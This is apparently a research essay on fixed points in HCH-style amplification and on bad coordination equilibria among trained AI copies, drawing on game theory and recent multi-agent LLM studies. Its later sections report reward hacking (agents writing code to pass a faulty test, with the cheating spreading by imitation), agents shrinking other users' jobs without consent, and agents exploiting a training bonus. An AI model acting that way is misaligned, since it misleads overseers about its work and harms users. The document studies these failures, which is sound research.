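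*Resource-Limited Reflective Oracles* describes a similar limit for programs that consult an oracle about other programs. The programs can't give themselves more computing time as they call one another, so every chain of calls has to end. This removes the infinite loop but, as with Shah's budgets, doesn't ensure that the last program in the chain contributes anything useful.

Shah traced the mistake to the lower copies not knowing what the copies above them had been asked. Under Christiano's post, Vaniver had already suggested that Hugh send down the whole chain of questions so far. The bottom copy would then see that it had been sent the top copy's question, and could do the sum or report that it had made no progress. But a chain can go on forever without repeating a question. If the copies turn "100 + 100" into "101 + 99", then "102 + 98", and so on, any number is still consistent as long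 as every copy gives it.

Reporting failure can also be a fixed point. In the toy tasks, the algorithm returned a question mark when the model's replies were inconsistent or inconclusive. A question mark is better than a confident 150, but two copies that rely on each other can keep exchanging question marks as easily as wrong numbers. Christiano and colleagues left question marks out when they measured whether the model was ready for harder problems, because a model can easily predict them without learning the task.

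### Who chooses among the solutions?

In 2018, cousin_it had also asked Christiano about multiple fixed points and had given a more alarming example, in which HCH might return a "universal answer" that brainwashes whoever reads it into returning the same answer. Christiano agreed that specifying the human isn't enough to specify HCH when questions don't reduce to simpler ones. He added that if a bad solution exists, designers need to work to rule it out and shouldn't expect a method to find the right one automatically.

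A brainwashing text seems unlikely to be a fixed point, because it would have to keep working after every copy rewrote it. A persuasive but mistaken framing of a problem is more plausible, since Hugh can put it in his own words without making it less persuasive.

Hubinger remarked that whatever selects among the fixed points could gain a lot of power over the final result. In Shah's loop, Hugh's rule puts no limit on the number, so the result depends entirely on something outside the rule, such as the bottom copy's guess or the answers the model happened to give at the start of training. Comparing the model with Hugh-consulting-the-model can't detect the problem, because the two match perfectly at every fixed point.

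### How a little independent work changes the result

Suppose each copy does some of the sum for itself. Its own estimate is 200, and it writes a weighted average that gives weight 0.2 to this estimate and 0.8 to the answer it gets from another copy. If $x_n$ is the answer after $n$ rounds, then

$$x_{n+1} = 0.2 \times 200 + 0.8\,x_n.$$

The only fixed point is 200. An initial answer of 150 becomes 160, then 168, then 174.4. The error starts at 50 and shrinks by a fifth each round, so it is about 5.4 after ten rounds and 0.6 after twenty. The bottom copy's guess still matters in a short chain, but its influence now fades as the budget grows.

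Even if each copy gives its own estimate a weight of only 0.01, the fixed point is still unique, though the error takes about 69 rounds to halve. The same holds for any numerical questions where changing every reply by at most $d$ changes Hugh's answer by at most $cd$, for some $c$ below 1. If the largest gap between two solutions were $D$, Hugh's answers when consulting them would differ by at most $cD$. But those answers are the solutions themselves, so $D$ is at most $cD$ and must be zero.

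Instead of averaging inside its answer, each copy can work out the sum alone with probability 0.2 and otherwise pass the question on. The average answer then satisfies the same equation, and a chain ends after five copies on average, so it doesn't need a budget.

The unique answer is only as accurate as the independent work. If Hugh's own estimate is 190, the answers settle at 190 and the loop adds nothing. Rewording the question can help a little if it leads to different mistakes. If Hugh estimates 200 for the sum and 190 for the product, the answers settle at about 195.6 and 194.4, close to the average of the two estimates. Shah thought loops might not matter much for a similar reason, since there are usually many ways to reach the truth and they are unlikely to all lead to the same wrong answer. He wasn't sure, and wanted to see experiments.

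Small errors in copying can build up, however. Christiano defined a version of HCH for a real predictor, which predicts what a human would say after consulting that same predictor. Its errors therefore affect both what the human reads and the final answer. If every prediction is 2 too high, the fixed point in the example solves $x = 40 + 0.8x + 2$, so the answer is 210, which is 10 too high.

The shortest-path task is a good example of independent work in a real training loop. The algorithm there asked the model for the very step it was looking for, so its subquestions didn't get simpler. Suppose that the model always names a neighbouring point, that its answers about distances are right, and that it names a good first step with probability $p$. If the algorithm took both of its candidates from the model and kept the better one, it would fail only when both were bad. The probability of a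 good step in the next round would be

$$1 - (1-p)^2.$$

This equals $p$ when $p = 1$, but also when $p = 0$, so a model that never named a good step would never learn to. In fact, half the time the algorithm replaced its second candidate with a random neighbour. If a random neighbour is a good step with probability $r$, the next round's probability is

$$1 - (1-p)\left(1 - \frac{p+r}{2}\right),$$

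which equals $p$ only when $p = 1$. With $r = 1/2$, a model that starts at zero reaches 0.25, then 0.53, then 0.77. The random neighbour is often a bad guess, but it doesn't come from the model, and that is enough to remove the bad fixed point.

### Repeated questions and absent-mindedness

In Shah's loop without budgets, the top and bottom copies both receive only the question "What is 100 + 100?" If one decision-maker chooses a rule for all the copies, it can't tell those two moments apart, so it is absent-minded in the same way as the driver on the highway.

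A visible budget changes this. The top copy reads "budget 3" and the bottom copy reads "budget 1", so the rule can assign them different actions, such as passing the question on at 3 and doing the sum at 1. *Efficient representations for team and imperfect-recall equilibrium computation* (2026) similarly assumes that players know how many actions have come before, which rules out absent-mindedness. Piccione and Rubinstein excluded any external device that would help the driver keep track of the exits. A budget written into the question is such a device, and so is Vaniver's chain of earlier questions.

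The copies have to be able to see the budget. If the system cuts off the chain after three calls without telling the copies, the top and bottom copies still have the same input. Tewolde and colleagues measure absent-mindedness by the largest number of times that one situation can come up in a run, which here would be two. Even a visible budget distinguishes a copy only from those above and below it, because two helpers with the same parent can still receive the same question and budget.

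### A consistent answer may not be an equilibrium

When all three copies in the budgeted chain answer 150, each one writes what Hugh would write in its position. If training rewards imitation, every copy has zero imitation loss and would do worse by changing to 200. The wrong answer, 150, is therefore a Nash equilibrium of the imitation game when the targets are fixed.

If the copies get outcome reward instead, they share a payoff of 1 when the top answer is 200 and 0 otherwise. Any one of the three could raise the payoff by writing 200, because the copies above it would pass the number back, so the same pattern of answers is no longer a Nash equilibrium. A copy might still not notice the mistake. Writing "200" counts as an available action even if the copy doesn't know it is right, and training might find it only by trial and error.

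| Pattern | Would Hugh's own rule produce it? | Nash equilibrium under outcome reward? |
|---|---|---|
| **All three copies say 150** | Yes | No |
| **Bottom copy says 200, others pass it back** | No, because Hugh would guess 150 | Yes |
| **Both helpers write short reports** | Yes, if Hugh habitually writes short reports | Yes |

The short reports from the format game can be both a fixed point of HCH and a bad equilibrium. So if a trained model matches its amplified version, a designer can't tell from this match alone whether one copy could improve the result, whether several copies would have to change together, or whether the result is already the best possible.

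Consistency and equilibrium do coincide if the copies maximise a payoff instead of imitating Hugh. Fallenstein and colleagues gave each player in a game an oracle that answered questions about every player's program, including its own. Each player used the oracle to find an action with the highest expected payoff, holding the others' programs fixed. They proved that the oracle's answers to the players are consistent exactly when the players are in a Nash equilibrium, and that every Nash equilibrium has a consistent oracle.

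The format game therefore has a consistent oracle for each of its three equilibria. Replacing imitation with maximisation would remove the 150, because any copy could correct it, but would leave the short reports.

*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) observes that it is unclear why players should learn any particular equilibrium strategy. It gives all players access to the same oracle, which avoids the infinite regress of players predicting one another. Sharing the oracle also ensures that they agree on which equilibrium they are in, but someone or something still has to choose the oracle, and the equilibrium may not be a good one.

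### A fixed point does not improve with more thinking

Adding another layer to a finished HCH has no effect, since Hugh consulting HCH is just HCH. Every copy is Hugh at the same moment, so he doesn't learn from one run to the next which ways of splitting a question tend to work, though a copy may read a better answer than it could have written.

Logical induction, by contrast, is a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements that haven't yet been proved or disproved. It works like a market that opens once a day, where the prices are the probabilities. Each trader is a strategy for betting on statements, and traders whose bets do well gain influence over later prices. *Bounded oracle induction* rebuilds the method using a reflective oracle with limited resources. In this version, traders can consult the market even though its prices depend on them, so each day's prices are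 already a fixed point, much like the answers in HCH. On this analogy, a whole HCH tree of any size corresponds to a single day of trading.

Unlike HCH, a logical inductor can correct itself from one day to the next. Suppose one trader always repeats the market's own answer to "100 + 100" and another counts it out. If the market starts at 150, repeating that answer is consistent. But once somebody reveals that the answer is 200, the trader who counted gains influence, and the market does better on similar questions later. HCH has no later days, and nobody reveals the answer. Logical inductors also provably trust their future opinions more than their present ones, while HCH has no comparable guarantee that a bigger tree is more trustworthy than a smaller one.

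The analogy is loose, because it isn't obvious how a trader can consult a market that includes the trader itself if every call has to go to a computation with fewer resources. Learning from feedback also carries a risk that HCH was partly meant to avoid. It favours whatever strategies score well, and a strategy with bad aims could build up influence by answering honestly and then use that influence on a question that matters. In HCH, all the judgment is supposed to come from Hugh. The designers could show Hugh that 150 was wrong and teach him to check his sums, but this would change $H$, and the new Hugh would have a different equation to satisfy.

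## What do bad coordination equilibria look like in trained systems?

The example of two helpers who settle on short reports is invented. Real teams of models often do worse than they could, but that alone doesn't show that they are in a bad equilibrium. Their payoffs may conflict, or training may have stopped while one copy could still have improved the result by changing only its own behavior.

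A designer could tell these explanations apart by retraining a few copies at a time. The designer first retrains one copy to raise $U$, the quality of the final answer, while keeping the others fixed, and tracks how well that copy still does on whatever its earlier training rewarded. If $U$ doesn't rise, the designer retrains two copies together.

| Retraining one copy alone | Retraining two together | Likely explanation |
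|---|---|---|
| **$U$ rises and so does the copy's original score** | Not needed | Training failed to optimise |
| **$U$ rises but the copy's original score falls** | Not needed | The payoffs conflict |
| **$U$ doesn't rise** | $U$ rises | Bad equilibrium |

If $U$ doesn't rise in either case, the copies may already be at the team optimum, or three or more of them may have to change at once to raise $U$.

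When copies share weights, retraining one retrains them all, so to test one copy alone the designer has to give it its own small set of added weights. Two helpers stuck on short reports won't escape through small changes even if they train together, so the two-copy test should start from a large change, such as telling both to write in full. If retraining one copy doesn't raise $U$, the training method may be at fault. The designer can check by replacing the copy's reply with a better one, written by hand or by a stronger model. If $U$ then rises, a better action was available and training failed to find it.

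No published study seems to have run the whole test on a tree of copies, but several experiments amount to part of it.

### Messages that carry no information

Suppose a helper reads the engineering files for a transit design and sends the top copy one word about the main risk, which is equally likely to be flooding, noise or delay. The top copy then picks a remedy. The payoff is 1 if the remedy fits the risk and 0 otherwise. If the helper always sends the same word, the top copy loses nothing by ignoring it, and as long as the top copy ignores it, the helper gains nothing by making it informative. Neither can raise the payoff by changing its behavior alone, and they succeed a third of the time.

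David Lewis introduced games like this in 1969 to study how signals could acquire meanings. In a pooling equilibrium, the sender ignores the facts and the receiver ignores the signal. According to Skyrms, in *Signals*, this equilibrium is dynamically unstable when all the possible facts are equally likely, so an evolving population won't end up there. Partial pooling equilibria are harder for a population to escape.

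In *Numerical Simulations of the Lewis Signaling Game*, Barrett (2006) gave the sender an urn for each state of the world, with one ball for each signal, and the receiver an urn for each signal, with one ball for each action. Both players drew at random, and whenever the action matched the state, each added another ball of the type they had drawn. This is a very simple kind of reinforcement learning with a common payoff. *The efficacy of human learning in Lewis Skyrms signaling games* (2021) describes it as provable that, with two equally likely states, the players almost certainly end up signalling perfectly. With more states, they often get stuck in imperfect signalling.

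| States, signals and actions | Runs with under 80% success after a million plays |
|---|---|
| **3** | 9.6% |
| **4** | 21.9% |
| **8** | 59.4% |

All the three-state failures Barrett saw had the same form. In the transit example, the helper uses two words for flooding and a single word for both noise and delay. The top copy always recognises flooding but has to guess between the other two, so it succeeds two thirds of the time. If only the helper changes, and starts using one of the flooding words for delay, the top copy still takes it to mean flooding. If only the top copy changes, and starts reading that word as delay, it gets some flooding cases wrong. This is a bad equilibrium because perfect signalling requires both to change.

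The copies can leave this equilibrium without losing any reward. The helper can stop using the spare word for flooding, the top copy is then free to read that word differently, and the helper can try using it for delay. But the first steps don't increase the reward, and the urn learners change more slowly as balls accumulate. In the four-state game, 32% of runs were failing after 10,000 plays, 22% after a million, and 19 runs out of 100 after a hundred million.

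Perfect signalling is harder to reach when some states are more likely than others. When one of three states came up 80% of the time and the others 10% each, none of Barrett's 100 runs reached it. In 37 of them the success rate was only 80%, which the receiver could have achieved by ignoring the signal and always assuming the common state. Consultation trees could easily include questions where one answer is similarly common. For example, a helper that looks for a rare flaw in a contract will nearly always report that there isn't one, and the top copy can do quite well without reading the report.

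These figures probably overstate the risk for language models. Natural language has plenty of spare words, and in a smaller set of four-state runs, one extra signal cut the failure rate from 18.5% to 3%. Words also have meanings before the copies start training. The learning method matters too. Shearer's *Coordination Games with Sequential Stochastic Learning and Language Emergence* proves that a different learning rule always reaches an optimal system. The more likely danger for language models is a reply like the earlier verdict that a design's costs "seem reasonable". Once the top copy stops relying on such replies, rewarding the final answer gives the helper no reason to write better ones.

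### When the best plan looks too risky

Two helpers may also avoid the best plan because it goes badly when only one of them tries it. Suppose each can build a detailed cost model in format A or format B, or write a plain summary, and the top copy merges the results. Two models in the same format are worth 10, and two summaries are worth 2. If the helpers build models in different formats, the merged total looks right but is badly wrong, and the result has a negative value, $k$.

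| | Second helper: A | Second helper: summary | Second helper: B |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First helper: A** | 10 | 0 | $k$ |
| **First helper: summary** | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| **First helper: B** | $k$ | 0 | 10 |

These payoffs come from the penalty game in Claus and Boutilier's *The Dynamics of Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems* (1998). The learners in that paper estimated each action's value from experience and at first chose almost at random. With a random partner, a model in format A is worth $(10 + 0 + k)/3$ on average and a summary is worth $2/3$, so the summary looks better whenever $k$ is below $-8$. Once both helpers favour the summary, it is the best response for each of them, and they keep choosing it.

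Sharing a rule doesn't help. If both helpers start by choosing each option a third of the time, shifting the shared rule towards the summary raises the payoff faster than shifting it towards either format, again whenever $k$ is below $-8$. Knowing the table isn't enough either. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) points out that agents can do arbitrarily badly together even if each chooses its part of some optimal plan, as when one helper picks A and the other picks B.

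More recent methods have the same problem. In *Optimistic Multi-Agent Policy Gradient* (2023), agents played the game for 25 rounds at a time. The standard methods averaged the maximum of 10 per round with no penalty, but 2 with a penalty of 25 or more. A method that updates more optimistically still averaged 10 at those penalties.

Claus and Boutilier's climbing game has a longer path to a bad equilibrium. *Benchmarking Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Cooperative Tasks* (2020) gives the same payoffs with the actions reordered.

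| | Second copy: 1 | Second copy: 2 | Second copy: 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First copy: 1** | 11 | −30 | 0 |
| **First copy: 2** | −30 | 7 | 0 |
| **First copy: 3** | 0 | 6 | 5 |

*On Centralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives each action's average payoff against a partner that chooses at random. For actions 1, 2 and 3, the averages are −19/3, −23/3 and 11/3 for the first copy, and −19/3, −17/3 and 5/3 for the second. Both copies therefore start with action 3, for a payoff of 5. In Claus and Boutilier's simulation, the second copy then found that action 2 earned 6 and switched to it. The first copy followed, and they settled at a payoff of 7.

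The outcome worth 11 is a long way from there. If both copies choose action 1 with probability $e$ and action 2 otherwise, the payoff is

$$7 - 74e + 78e^2,$$

which doesn't get back above 7 until $e$ is about 0.95.

The pair that settles at 7 is in a bad equilibrium, since neither copy can gain by switching alone. But the learners in *On Centralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* stopped at 5, which is a failure to optimise, because the second copy could still have gained by switching to action 2. In *Optimistic Multi-Agent Policy Gradient*, two standard methods averaged 7 per round and a third averaged 6, which is not the payoff of any stable pair of actions in the table. The same game can therefore lead to a bad equilibrium or a failure to optimise, depending on the learner.

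A consultation tree would be at risk of a bad equilibrium wherever the top copy handles a half-finished plan badly. *Pareto Actor-Critic for Equilibrium Selection in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) uses a physical version of this problem, in which two agents must push a boulder together and lose points for trying alone.

### One copy does all the work

If a helper's replies are useless, the top copy has to solve the whole problem itself, and if the top copy does that anyway, the helper has no reason to make an effort. *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports something like this in ReMA, a training framework in which a planner sets goals and checks progress, and a reasoner does the calculations. The two take turns, run on the same weights with different instructions, and share a single reward for the final answer.

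The researchers measured each agent's influence by blocking the model's attention to one turn and recording how much this changed the probabilities of the words in the next turn. As a 7-billion-parameter model trained, the reasoner's influence rose slightly and then fell almost to zero. The reasoner often returned a blank or repeated what the planner had told it.

| System | Average on seven maths benchmarks |
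|---|---|
| **Planner and reasoner, untrained** | 50.2% |
| **Planner and reasoner, trained with ReMA** | 52.0% |
| **One agent, trained alone** | 55.1% |
| **Planner and reasoner, after the repair** | 58.4% |

Zhang and colleagues traced much of this apparent bad equilibrium to a fault in ReMA's training formula, which divided each attempt's contribution to training by its number of turns. If two attempts both reach the right answer, one in two turns and the other in four, each turn in the shorter attempt counts twice as much. Attempts with blank or repetitive replies tended to be shorter early in training, so the formula favoured them even when those replies didn't improve the answer. ReMA's training reward also fell to zero after 150 steps, which shouldn't happen to a team at an equilibrium.

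The repair removed the division and added rewards for turns that influenced later ones and for well-judged fresh starts. The repaired system scored 52.3% on a set of olympiad problems. Putting the division back lowered the score to 47.9%, while leaving out the reward for influence lowered it to 45.3%, so the division can't be the whole explanation. Some of the laziness may be a real equilibrium, or it may come from giving every turn the same credit. Replacing the reasoner's blanks with good calculations while leaving the planner alone would help to show which. If the final answers improved, the reasoner could have done better without any change to the planner.

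*Kimi K2.5*, a paper from the Chinese company Moonshot, describes a similar problem, "serial collapse", in a tree with a manager. The top copy gets stuck in a local optimum where it does everything itself although it could use helpers. Moonshot's announcement of Kimi K2.5 calls this a common failure. A top copy that is bad at splitting tasks gets little from its helpers, so it stops using them and never learns to split tasks well.

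Moonshot's case is a failure to optimise, because the top copy could do better by changing alone but training doesn't find the improvement. It isn't an equilibrium between learning copies, since the helpers were frozen. From outside, though, it looks the same as two copies that have each stopped relying on the other.

The temporary bonus for starting helpers was meant to prevent serial collapse, but it created the opposite temptation, which was to start many helpers without dividing the task in any useful way. Moonshot calls this spurious parallelism. Besides a bonus for finished subtasks, the team limited what it called critical steps,

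$$\sum_t \left(S_t + \max_i S_{t,i}\right),$$

where $S_t$ is the number of steps the top copy takes in stage $t$ and $S_{t,i}$ is the number that helper $i$ takes. Three helpers that take 10 steps each cost 11 critical steps, including one for the top copy. If one helper takes 28 steps and the other two take one each, the cost is 29, so idle helpers save nothing.

On searches that cover many sources, Moonshot's agent swarm scored 79.0% on a combined measure of accuracy and completeness, compared with 72.8% for a single agent, and ran up to 4.5 times faster. But using more helpers doesn't always save more time. In *SwarmBench* (2026), Kimi K2.5 ran the most helpers at once, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 saved at least as much time with slightly fewer. There is little public evidence on serial collapse. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* lists Moonshot's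 system as the only industrial one in its collection whose developer publicly reports training the top copy by reinforcement learning.

### Problems that nobody takes responsibility for

Teams can also go wrong without joint training. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single Claude models with teams of nine copies, one manager and eight coders. The manager divided a programming task into eight parts and gave one to each coder. All nine had the same overall goal and could see the same files.

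One task was to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge cost $500. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis. Catching 27 of them, the fewest that would meet the 95% goal, would cost an average of at least $1,445 per patient, so the agents had to choose between the goals. The researchers used the single agent's choice as their standard.

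With Claude Mythos Preview, the team's program caught cases at a rate 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and no more than about 5 for the remaining two. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, the gap was smallest for Mythos Preview, at 3 points, and ranged from 12 to 17 points for the other models.

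The researchers attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility. Coders kept to their own parts, so teams were less likely to test the finished program, notice that it missed patients, and fix it. The single agent's average advantage across all five models was 24 points, but only 4 after a statistical adjustment for those three behaviours. This is fairly good evidence about the sepsis task, but on the news task the behaviours consistently explained part of the gap for only one model.

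A common-interest game can produce a mild version of this. Suppose eight identical coders independently decide whether to check, each check costs the team 0.1, and a single check is enough to prevent a loss of 1. The best shared rule is for each coder to check with probability 0.28, which leaves about a 7% chance that nobody does. Under the best rule, the chance that nobody checks is always smaller than the cost of a check divided by the loss it prevents, so the game could explain a 59-point gap only if a check cost more than half as much as the loss.

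The sepsis teams were probably not in a bad equilibrium, because one coder could evidently do much better while the other seven did not change. Srinivasan and colleagues also ran teams in which the manager made one coder responsible for the safety of the whole program. This is close to changing one copy alone, although the manager's instructions change too. The change raised the average score by 26 points, slightly more than the single agent's advantage, though the results were uneven for two of the five models.

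The remaining explanations are a failure to optimise and a conflict of payoffs. Developers train models to follow instructions closely, and a coder that rewrites other people's files may be violating those instructions. If earlier training rewarded staying within an assigned task, a coder that stayed within its task scored well by its own standard while the team did badly. The second part of the test would distinguish the two explanations by showing whether a coder that learns to check everything loses some of its original score.

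### Agents that serve different people

The payoffs clearly differ in *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026). Each agent served its own user, and the users had to share a resource, such as a computing budget or a clinic's calendar. The researchers compared these teams with a coordinator, a single agent that served everyone. The table gives the results for two Claude models. The first two settings are scored as a share of the best possible outcome, and the third as the share of urgent patients whose booking succeeded.

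| Setting | Team, Opus 5 | Coordinator, Opus 5 | Team, Sonnet 5 | Coordinator, Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Shared computing budget** | 30% | 64% | 12% | 32% |
| **Software changes before a deadline** | 81% | 92% | 78% | 93% |
| **Urgent clinic appointments** | 70.5% | 84.3% | 65.3% | 74.2% |

The users' competing interests could explain some of the behaviour. In the budget setting, GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run. Yet the group usually scored higher in runs where this happened than in other runs of the same scenario.

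Much of the shortfall had causes other than competition. As budget teams grew from 4 to 16 agents, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66% to 10%. Competition doesn't explain this drop, because an agent that never submits a job isn't serving its own user either. At the clinic, Paliskara and colleagues told every agent to insist on a same-day booking, to act on information from other callers such as relatives, and to book before ending the call. Success rose to 95.3% for Opus 5 and 91.8% for Sonnet 5, well above both coordinators, even though each agent still served its own patient.

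In a third kind of case, the agents missed messages. Groups of users ordered food or booked trips together, and one user made a special request. The request nearly always went to the agent that placed the final order, but that agent had it in view only 47% to 67% of the time when it placed the order. The researchers reran failed Opus 5 cases with a rule that blocked checkout until the agent had read its messages, and 73% then honoured the request, compared with 46% in a rerun without the rule. The problem was missing information rather than incentives, because the agent had acted too early.

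The inactivity and the unread messages could carry over to a tree of copies, but the conflict wouldn't directly, because the tree has no separate users. For example, sixteen helpers with a common payoff might each leave a shared budget for someone else to manage, and a top copy might answer before all the replies had arrived.

### Cheating that spreads from copy to copy

Some bad patterns spread by imitation even though nobody gains from matching anyone else. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems with one faulty test. Agents could submit correct code that failed the test, report the fault, or cheat by writing code just to pass the test, which the instructions forbade. The study covered 17 experiments and 20,111 agents, all with fixed weights.

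In the first experiment, 7% of agents cheated when working alone. In teams that shared a record of past submissions, 94% of agents cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, compared with 4% of those who had seen only honest work. Models differed a great deal, and Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

The agents may have taken the accepted cheat as permission, or they may have learned from it how to cheat. Vaid found evidence for both. Of 68 single agents told that code would be accepted if it passed the visible tests, 30 cheated without an example to copy, compared with 4 of 68 who weren't told this. Showing single agents a working cheat with no label or author raised cheating from 4 of 60 to 12 of 60. An AI reviewer turned down all but one of 172 cheats, but this helped only partly, as 59 of the 172 agents who saw them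 still cheated.

This isn't obviously a bad equilibrium, because no agent's best move depends on a teammate changing first. If agents are rewarded for following the rules, any of them could do better by reporting the fault on its own. If they are rewarded for passing the tests, cheating is the best choice whatever the others do, and the conflict is between the test score and what the designer wants.

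The pattern is more like a fixed point of HCH, because what one copy does depends on what it reads from another. As a rough calculation, suppose each agent in a chain sees only the submission before its own, cheats 94% of the time after a cheat, and cheats 4% of the time after honest work. The long-run share of cheats, $x$, then satisfies

$$x = 0.94x + 0.04(1-x),$$

so $x = 0.4$. A tendency to cheat 4% of the time after honest work becomes a 40% rate across the chain. In larger networks, where each of 256 agents saw six neighbours' work and no submission carried an accepted label, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

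How far cheating would spread in a consultation tree depends on what the copies pass on. Agents who had seen an accepted cheat and then got a new problem in the same conversation cheated 70% of the time, compared with 32% for agents who started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rate was 39%. A copy in weak HCH would therefore have less to imitate than a copy in strong HCH, which can follow pointers into other copies' work.

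## What decides which equilibrium training reaches?

The format game has three equilibria: both helpers write full reports, both write short ones, or both choose at random. An equilibrium concept identifies the patterns in which no helper has a reason to change its choice if the other doesn't, but the learning process determines which one the helpers reach. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* traces much of the confusion between game theorists and machine-learning researchers to this point. Game theorists treat a Nash equilibrium as a condition that a pattern can satisfy, while machine-learning researchers treat it as the outcome training should reach. In the format game, "training converged to a Nash equilibrium" could mean a payoff of 10, 6 or 3.75.

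### Where training starts

If both helpers share one rule and write in full with probability $p$, the slope of their expected payoff is

$$\frac{d}{dp}\left[10p^2 + 6(1-p)^2\right] = 20p - 12(1-p) = 32p - 12.$$

Gradient ascent changes $p$ by a small multiple of this slope, which is negative below 3/8 and positive above it. If the multiple is 0.01, the distance from 3/8 grows by 32% each step. A model that starts at $p = 0.36$ writes only short reports after 12 steps, and one that starts at $p = 0.39$ writes only full reports after 14.

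An equilibrium's basin of attraction is the set of starting points from which training reaches it. If every starting probability is equally likely, training reaches the short-report equilibrium 37.5% of the time and the full-report equilibrium 62.5% of the time. It reaches the random equilibrium only if the starting probability is exactly 3/8.

The odds change when the helpers have separate rules, each with its own probability. Gradient ascent then leads to full reports if the average of the two starting probabilities is above 3/8. Two independent random starts meet that condition 71.9% of the time, because a helper that starts with a high probability can raise the other's.

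Panageas and Piliouras did this kind of calculation for a different learning rule in *Average Case Performance of Replicator Dynamics in Potential Games* (2014). Under replicator dynamics, the probability of an option grows in proportion to how much better it does than the player's average. When the good equilibrium is worth twice the bad one and a mismatch is worth nothing, 73.6% of random starts lead to the good one. Full reports are worth only 10/6 times as much as short ones, and the paper's general bounds imply that between 62.5% and 71.9% of random starts lead to full reports.

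The better equilibrium has the larger basin in any common-interest game of this shape. If the two matching pairs are worth $a$ and $b$, with $a$ the larger, and a mismatch is worth $c$, a shared rule has to start above

$$\frac{b-c}{(a-c)+(b-c)},$$

which is always less than one half. This depends on the payoff being common. In the stag hunt that Panageas and Piliouras analyse, two players get 5 each for hunting a stag together and 2 each for hunting hares. A player who hunts the stag alone gets 0 while the hare hunter gets 4. Here the basins are the other way round, and 73.6% of starts lead to hares.

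A common payoff isn't enough to protect larger trees. Suppose $n$ helpers each report on one design, and the comparison is worth 10 if every report is full. Otherwise the top copy trims all the reports to the short format, for a value of 6 minus 0.1 for each full report that it had to trim. The shared rule then has to start above

$$p = \left(\frac{0.1}{4+0.1n}\right)^{1/(n-1)}.$$

| Helpers | Starting probability needed to reach full reports |
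|---|---|
| **2** | 2% |
| **3** | 15% |
| **10** | 65% |
| **30** | 86% |

A wasted report does very little harm, but with thirty helpers a full report almost never helps unless nearly everyone else already writes in full.

Game theorists often predict that players will settle on the risk-dominant option. In a two-player game, this is the option that does better against a partner who picks at random. With two players and two options, it has the larger basin under replicator dynamics. *Evolutionary and asymptotic stability in symmetric multi-player games* gives an example with more players where the risk-dominant option has the smaller basin. The learning rule also matters. *Population dynamics with a stable efficient equilibrium* proposes a rule under which the efficient option has a much larger basin than the risk-dominant one.

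### How often local search finds the best rule

Emmons and colleagues measured this on games from GAMUT, a program that generates test games. They sampled 100 games for each combination of 2 to 5 players and 2 to 5 actions per player. In the random games, every payoff was a random number between −100 and 100. In the coordination games, payoffs were positive if all players chose the same action and negative otherwise, much like the format game.

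The search for the best shared rule in each game used ten runs of a standard optimisation method and ten of replicator dynamics, all from random starts. A run counted as successful if it matched the best of the twenty, because finding the true optimum is NP-hard.

| | 2 players, 2 actions | 5 players, 5 actions |
|---|---|---|
| **Random games, single run** | 92–93% | 30–31% |
| **Random games, best of ten** | 100% | 87–91% |
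| **Coordination games, single run** | 58–59% | 24–25% |
| **Coordination games, best of ten** | 99–100% | 90–92% |

Across all sizes, single runs succeeded between 24% and 93% of the time, and the best of ten runs succeeded at least 87% of the time. These figures may be somewhat too high, since all twenty runs could have missed the optimum. Even so, the starting point seems to matter more than the learning rule in small games, since the two methods never differed by more than a few percentage points.

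In 36% to 60% of the random games, depending on size, the best shared rule involved randomising. Such a rule is unstable in the sense of the second theorem by Emmons and colleagues, because players can raise the payoff by making small changes in different directions. The best rule never involved randomising in the coordination games, where it is always for everyone to do the same thing.

### Restarts

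The simplest remedy is to restart training. In the format game, ten runs from uniformly random starts would all end at short reports only about once in 18,000 attempts. Restarting is less reliable on the largest random games, where ten runs of replicator dynamics succeeded 87% of the time. If each run had an independent 30% chance of success, ten runs would succeed 97% of the time. The rate is presumably lower because some games are much harder than others.

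The problem is worse for language models because restarts usually begin from the same pretrained weights. If the pretrained model writes in full 20% of the time, a run with a new random seed also starts at about 0.2 and ends at short reports. If the starts instead varied around 0.3 with a standard deviation of 0.05, each run would have about a 7% chance of starting above 3/8, and ten runs would have only about an even chance of including one that does.

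A designer therefore needs restarts that differ in the behaviour that matters. They could start one run by prompting for full reports and another by prompting for short ones, then compare the final payoffs. This works when the designer has thought of the alternatives, but it helps much less when nobody has noticed the bad convention.

### Training order and temporary incentives

Training on simple questions first can move the model into a different basin. Suppose that on simple questions one full report is useful even if the other is short, and the payoff is 10 for two full reports, 8 for one of each and 6 for two short ones. The expected payoff is then $6 + 4p$, which increases with $p$. With the same step size as before, a model that starts at $p = 0.1$ reaches $p = 0.38$ after seven steps. If training then switches to the original format game, the model carries on to full reports.

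Starting with simple questions can also do harm. If these questions need only short reports, and each full report wastes 1, the slope is −2. A model that starts at 0.6, inside the good basin, falls to 0.36 after twelve steps, and training on harder questions then leads it to short reports. Christiano and colleagues also moved from small problems to large ones, but to keep the training targets reliable. Their toy tasks don't show which conventions an easy start would encourage when a task allows several.

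A temporary bonus has the same effect more directly. A bonus of 6 for every full report adds 12 to the slope, which becomes $32p$ and is positive for any model that ever writes in full. The designer can remove the bonus once $p$ is above 3/8. A model can exploit the bonus while it lasts. Moonshot used a temporary bonus for starting helpers, and it encouraged many pointless ones.

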